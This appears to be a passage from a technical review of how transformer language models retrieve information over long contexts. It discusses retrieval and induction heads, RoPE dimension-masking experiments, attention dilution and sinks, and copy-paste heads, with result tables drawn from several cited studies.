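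Wu, Du and Peng also measured both weaknesses in 49 long-context task settings. In Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reasoning tasks were more prone to semantic reversal, and tasks with several candidate keys to positional insensitivity. This seems hard to reconcile with an induction account, in which the distant match shouldn't need precise positions. But the measure ranks tasks relative to one another, so it doesn't show that insensitivity caused the errors.

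They then adjusted the fast pairs in selected heads, which raised accuracy in 63% of the Qwen settings, by up to 20 points, and in 65% of the Llama settings, by up to 25 points. These gains are probably overestimates, because each is the best result from several adjustments, selected and measured on the same examples.

### Removing the slow dimensions

If retrieval heads match content over long distances, they should need the slow dimensions much more than the fast ones. Chiang and Yogatama (2025), in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, tested this in three models with 128 dimensions per head. They gave each model 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and masked either 32 fast or 32 slow dimensions in the retrieval heads. They identified these heads by how strongly the question and answer attended to the documents, so a head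 could qualify without copying anything.

| Model | Dimensions masked | Accuracy, answer in first document | Accuracy, answer in last document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 60.5 | 48.6 |
| | 32 fast | 59.5 | 47.9 |
| | 32 slow | 4.1 | 36.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | None | 59.3 | 57.2 |
| | 32 fast | 60.8 | 57.0 |
| | 32 slow | 29.9 | 46.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 60.4 | 58.6 |
| | 32 fast | 60.7 | 57.7 |
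| | 32 slow | 0.3 | 1.0 |

In Llama and OLMo, masking the slow dimensions did far more damage when the answer was in the first document, the one farthest from the question. Each prompt contains 20 documents wherever the answer is, so dilution can't easily explain the difference. Qwen failed whether the answer was near or far, perhaps because its heads use the slow dimensions for nearby matches too.

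Bayram points out that these models store the two dimensions of a pair 64 places apart, so the last 32 dimensions in storage are not the 32 slowest. But they all belong to the slower half of the pairs, so the contrast holds even if Chiang and Yogatama used the storage order.

Bayram repeated the experiment with better controls, selecting dimensions by their actual speed and zeroing them in the top 30 retrieval heads of OLMo-2-7B. The table shows needle accuracy in texts of 4,096 tokens.

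| Dimensions zeroed per head | Slowest dimensions | Random dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.985 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.885 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 0.175 | 0.98 |
| 48 | 0.115 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.07 | 0.375 |

Zeroing the 16 fastest dimensions had no effect, and neither did zeroing the 16 slowest in other heads from the same layers. The model's ability to predict ordinary text also barely changed. In Qwen2.5-7B, zeroing the 16 slowest dimensions reduced needle accuracy to 0.31, but it also made ordinary text noticeably harder to predict, so the effect was less specific to retrieval.

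Bayram also reports that dependence on slow dimensions grows with context, citing accuracy in Qwen of 0.28 at 4,096 tokens and 0.22 at 8,192. This is weak evidence from a single run at each length. If both runs used 200 samples, as the main experiment did, the difference is 12 answers and could easily be chance.

These results could mean that retrieval heads use the slow dimensions to encode long-range position, as Bayram suggests, or to match content reliably at any distance. Oskin gave all the distant tokens the same position and Mistral-7B still retrieved every code, which favors content matching. An induction head would need the slow dimensions to match content in this way.

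Neither study tested heads chosen by induction score, and nobody else seems to have done so. If retrieval heads are induction heads, zeroing the slow dimensions of the top induction heads should disrupt matches thousands of tokens away. The damage could be smaller at a gap of 25 tokens, where the fast dimensions might still help. But this pattern alone wouldn't be strong evidence that the heads are the same, since any head that matches content from far away could benefit from slow dimensions.

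A more specific test would be to zero the fast dimensions of previous-token heads. If retrieval uses the induction circuit, this should impair retrieval, even though zeroing the fast dimensions of the retrieval heads themselves has almost no effect.

### Literal matches last longer than descriptions

Oskin found that models can retrieve a distant passage when it shares a word with the question, but usually not when the question describes it in entirely different words. When the passage was near the question, retrieval by description worked 95% of the time. At 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, it worked between 0% and 16% of the time in every model he measured, including one with 70 billion parameters.

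This is expected if long-range retrieval relies on induction heads that match words. It could also happen if a description produces a weaker match than a repeated word, because dilution would then affect the description at shorter context lengths. With a margin of 5 instead of 8, the target's share of attention would be 0.60 among 100 distractors and only 0.0015 among 100,000. The same head could then match by meaning at short range and seem to match only words at long range.

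Oskin also built a system that lets Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B answer questions about texts of up to a million tokens without retraining. It keeps the last 8,192 tokens and uses an index of unusual words to fill another 16,384 positions with relevant passages, all within the distances the models saw in training. When asked for codes by name, the models found 99 or 100 out of 100. So the stored keys and values of a distant passage still work when few enough other tokens compete for attention and the positions are familiar. But the index does much of the searching, so the result doesn't show that a head could find the passage among a million tokens.

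### Induction scores at longer gaps

The original test for induction heads covers very short distances. Olsson and colleagues repeated 25 random tokens four times, so the correct token was always fewer than 75 positions back. Tang and colleagues' much longer test had a gap of only about 2,500 tokens. No published study seems to have measured induction scores for the same heads as the gap grew from hundreds to tens of thousands of tokens.

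Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, come closest, but at shorter range. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, gave them random sequences of various lengths, each repeated once, and counted the heads with induction scores above 0.3. When the whole text was 128 tokens long, the ordinary models had 13 to 15 such heads. They also measured how well the models copied, which matters because a head's score can fall below the cutoff at greater lengths either because the head has stopped matching or only because its attention is diluted, and the count doesn't distinguish the two.

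The ordinary models copied worse as the gap grew. At a gap of about 1,024 tokens, well within the training length, the full-attention model's average loss on the repeated tokens was 13.8, compared with 10.8 for guessing uniformly among all tokens. This suggests that the model made little use of the first copy. It doesn't necessarily mean that copying made the predictions worse, because a model trained on ordinary text assigns low probability to random tokens, so its loss on them can be higher than that of uniform guessing even without any copying.

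The experiment varies the length of the copied sequence along with the gap, so the longer tests also have more random tokens that could interfere with matching. Keeping the sequence at, say, 50 tokens and lengthening only the text between its copies would avoid this.

### The same heads matter at medium and long range

In *SEAL*, Lee, Seok and colleagues (2025) compared the importance of heads at different input lengths, but didn't measure induction scores. They gave LongChat-7B, a model with a 32,000-token context, many lines that each paired a key with a number, then asked for one of the numbers. Accuracy fell from 0.98 at 9,000 tokens to 0.54 at 23,000 and 0.32 at 31,000.

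They then removed one head at a time. Some removals lowered accuracy by about 20% or more, and others raised it by a similar amount. The effects were consistent at medium and long lengths, which suggests that the model doesn't switch to different heads for long texts. Heads that work at 9,000 tokens seem to stay involved at 31,000, but they either work less well or are subject to more interference from other heads.

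Rescaling the heads' outputs recovered much of the lost accuracy. Reducing the output of the harmful heads by 10% raised accuracy at 31,000 tokens from 0.32 to 0.56. When Lee and colleagues learned a scaling factor for every head from 50 artificial examples, accuracy rose to 0.80. Scaling a head's output doesn't directly change where that head attends, so the right information must often have reached some heads already. In one failure, the model answered 24856 instead of 24819. At the first wrong digit, the correct 1 had a high logit, but the incorrect 5 had a higher one. A diluted match could produce this kind of error, but heads promoting digits from other lines could too.

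### When retrieval heads attend to the first token

Attention sinks are the first token and the few others that heads attend to by default. Oskin found that 60% of all attention in Mistral-7B went to sinks in texts of 2,048 tokens, though he defined sinks broadly, including the first 64 positions and all line breaks. In two of the layers, the model did worse when he spread a head's sink attention evenly over the last 64 tokens than when he switched the head off, so attending to a sink seems to let a head contribute very little.

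The retrieval heads that Wu and colleagues studied did this when the model invented an answer. When the model instead copied irrelevant text from the haystack, the heads were active but attended to the wrong passage.

Dilution alone can't make a head switch from the needle to the first token. If the needle's score is $t$ and the first token's is $f$, the ratio of their attention shares is $e^{t-f}$ however many other tokens there are, so extra text reduces both shares by the same proportion. For the first token to overtake the needle, the needle's score must fall or the first token's must rise.

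Wu and colleagues attribute invented answers to inactive retrieval heads, but the causation could also run the other way. If the model has already written "Golden Gate", an induction head has no "Gate" in the needle to match, so it would be expected to attend to the first token. A head that attends to the first token just before the first wrong word may have helped cause the error, while one that stops attending to the needle only afterwards may just be responding to the wrong answer.

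### Out of range or beyond the trained length

Heads with a short fixed window fail at long range, regardless of the context length the model was trained on. Godey and Artzi trained some models in which every head sees only the last 256 tokens. They hid a seven-digit number in texts of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens, and these models found it only 14.3% of the time.

A head with full attention may instead work up to the lengths seen in training and fail beyond them. At greater distances, RoPE's slowly rotating dimension pairs reach angles that did not occur in training. The head's inputs may also change, because the new distances affect earlier layers too.

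Godey and Artzi's main experiment helps separate these problems. They added a "copy-paste head" after the last layer. This head compares the model's current state with its state at every earlier position and copies tokens from the best matches. The comparison applies no RoPE rotation. The table shows the percentage of hidden numbers found by models trained on texts of about 4,000 tokens.

| Attention in the ordinary layers | Without copy-paste head | With copy-paste head |
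|---|---|---|
| Full | 49.7 | 54.8 |
| Mixture of full and 256-token window | 58.2 | 83.6 |
| 256-token window only | 14.3 | 99.4 |

The last model is very close to a two-step induction mechanism. Its ordinary layers can't attend more than 256 tokens back, but they can record which token came before each position, and the copy-paste head makes the distant match. The model worked almost perfectly at up to 16 times its training length, so long-distance matching doesn't have to fail in contexts longer than those in training. However, the filler text was neutral, and harder distractors might have reduced the score.

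Adding the same component to the full-attention model helped much less. Its ordinary layers had to work at distances that hadn't occurred in training, which may have corrupted the states that the copy-paste head compares. A retrieval head in a standard model could fail for the same reason, even if its own matching rule still worked.

Different causes of failure should leave different traces in a head's attention:

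| Cause | Attention to the target | Most-attended position |
|---|---|---|
| Dilution | Falls gradually as the text grows | The target |
| A strong distractor | Falls when the distractor appears | The distractor |
| A failed match | Close to zero | Often the first token |
| A window that is too short | Exactly zero outside the window | A token inside the window |

Researchers could separate the effect of distance from the dilution of attention by keeping the text at a fixed length and moving only the first copy of a repeated sequence. A head with a short window would stop attending to the first copy at the same distance in every text. If a head fails only beyond the trained length, further training on longer texts should extend its range.
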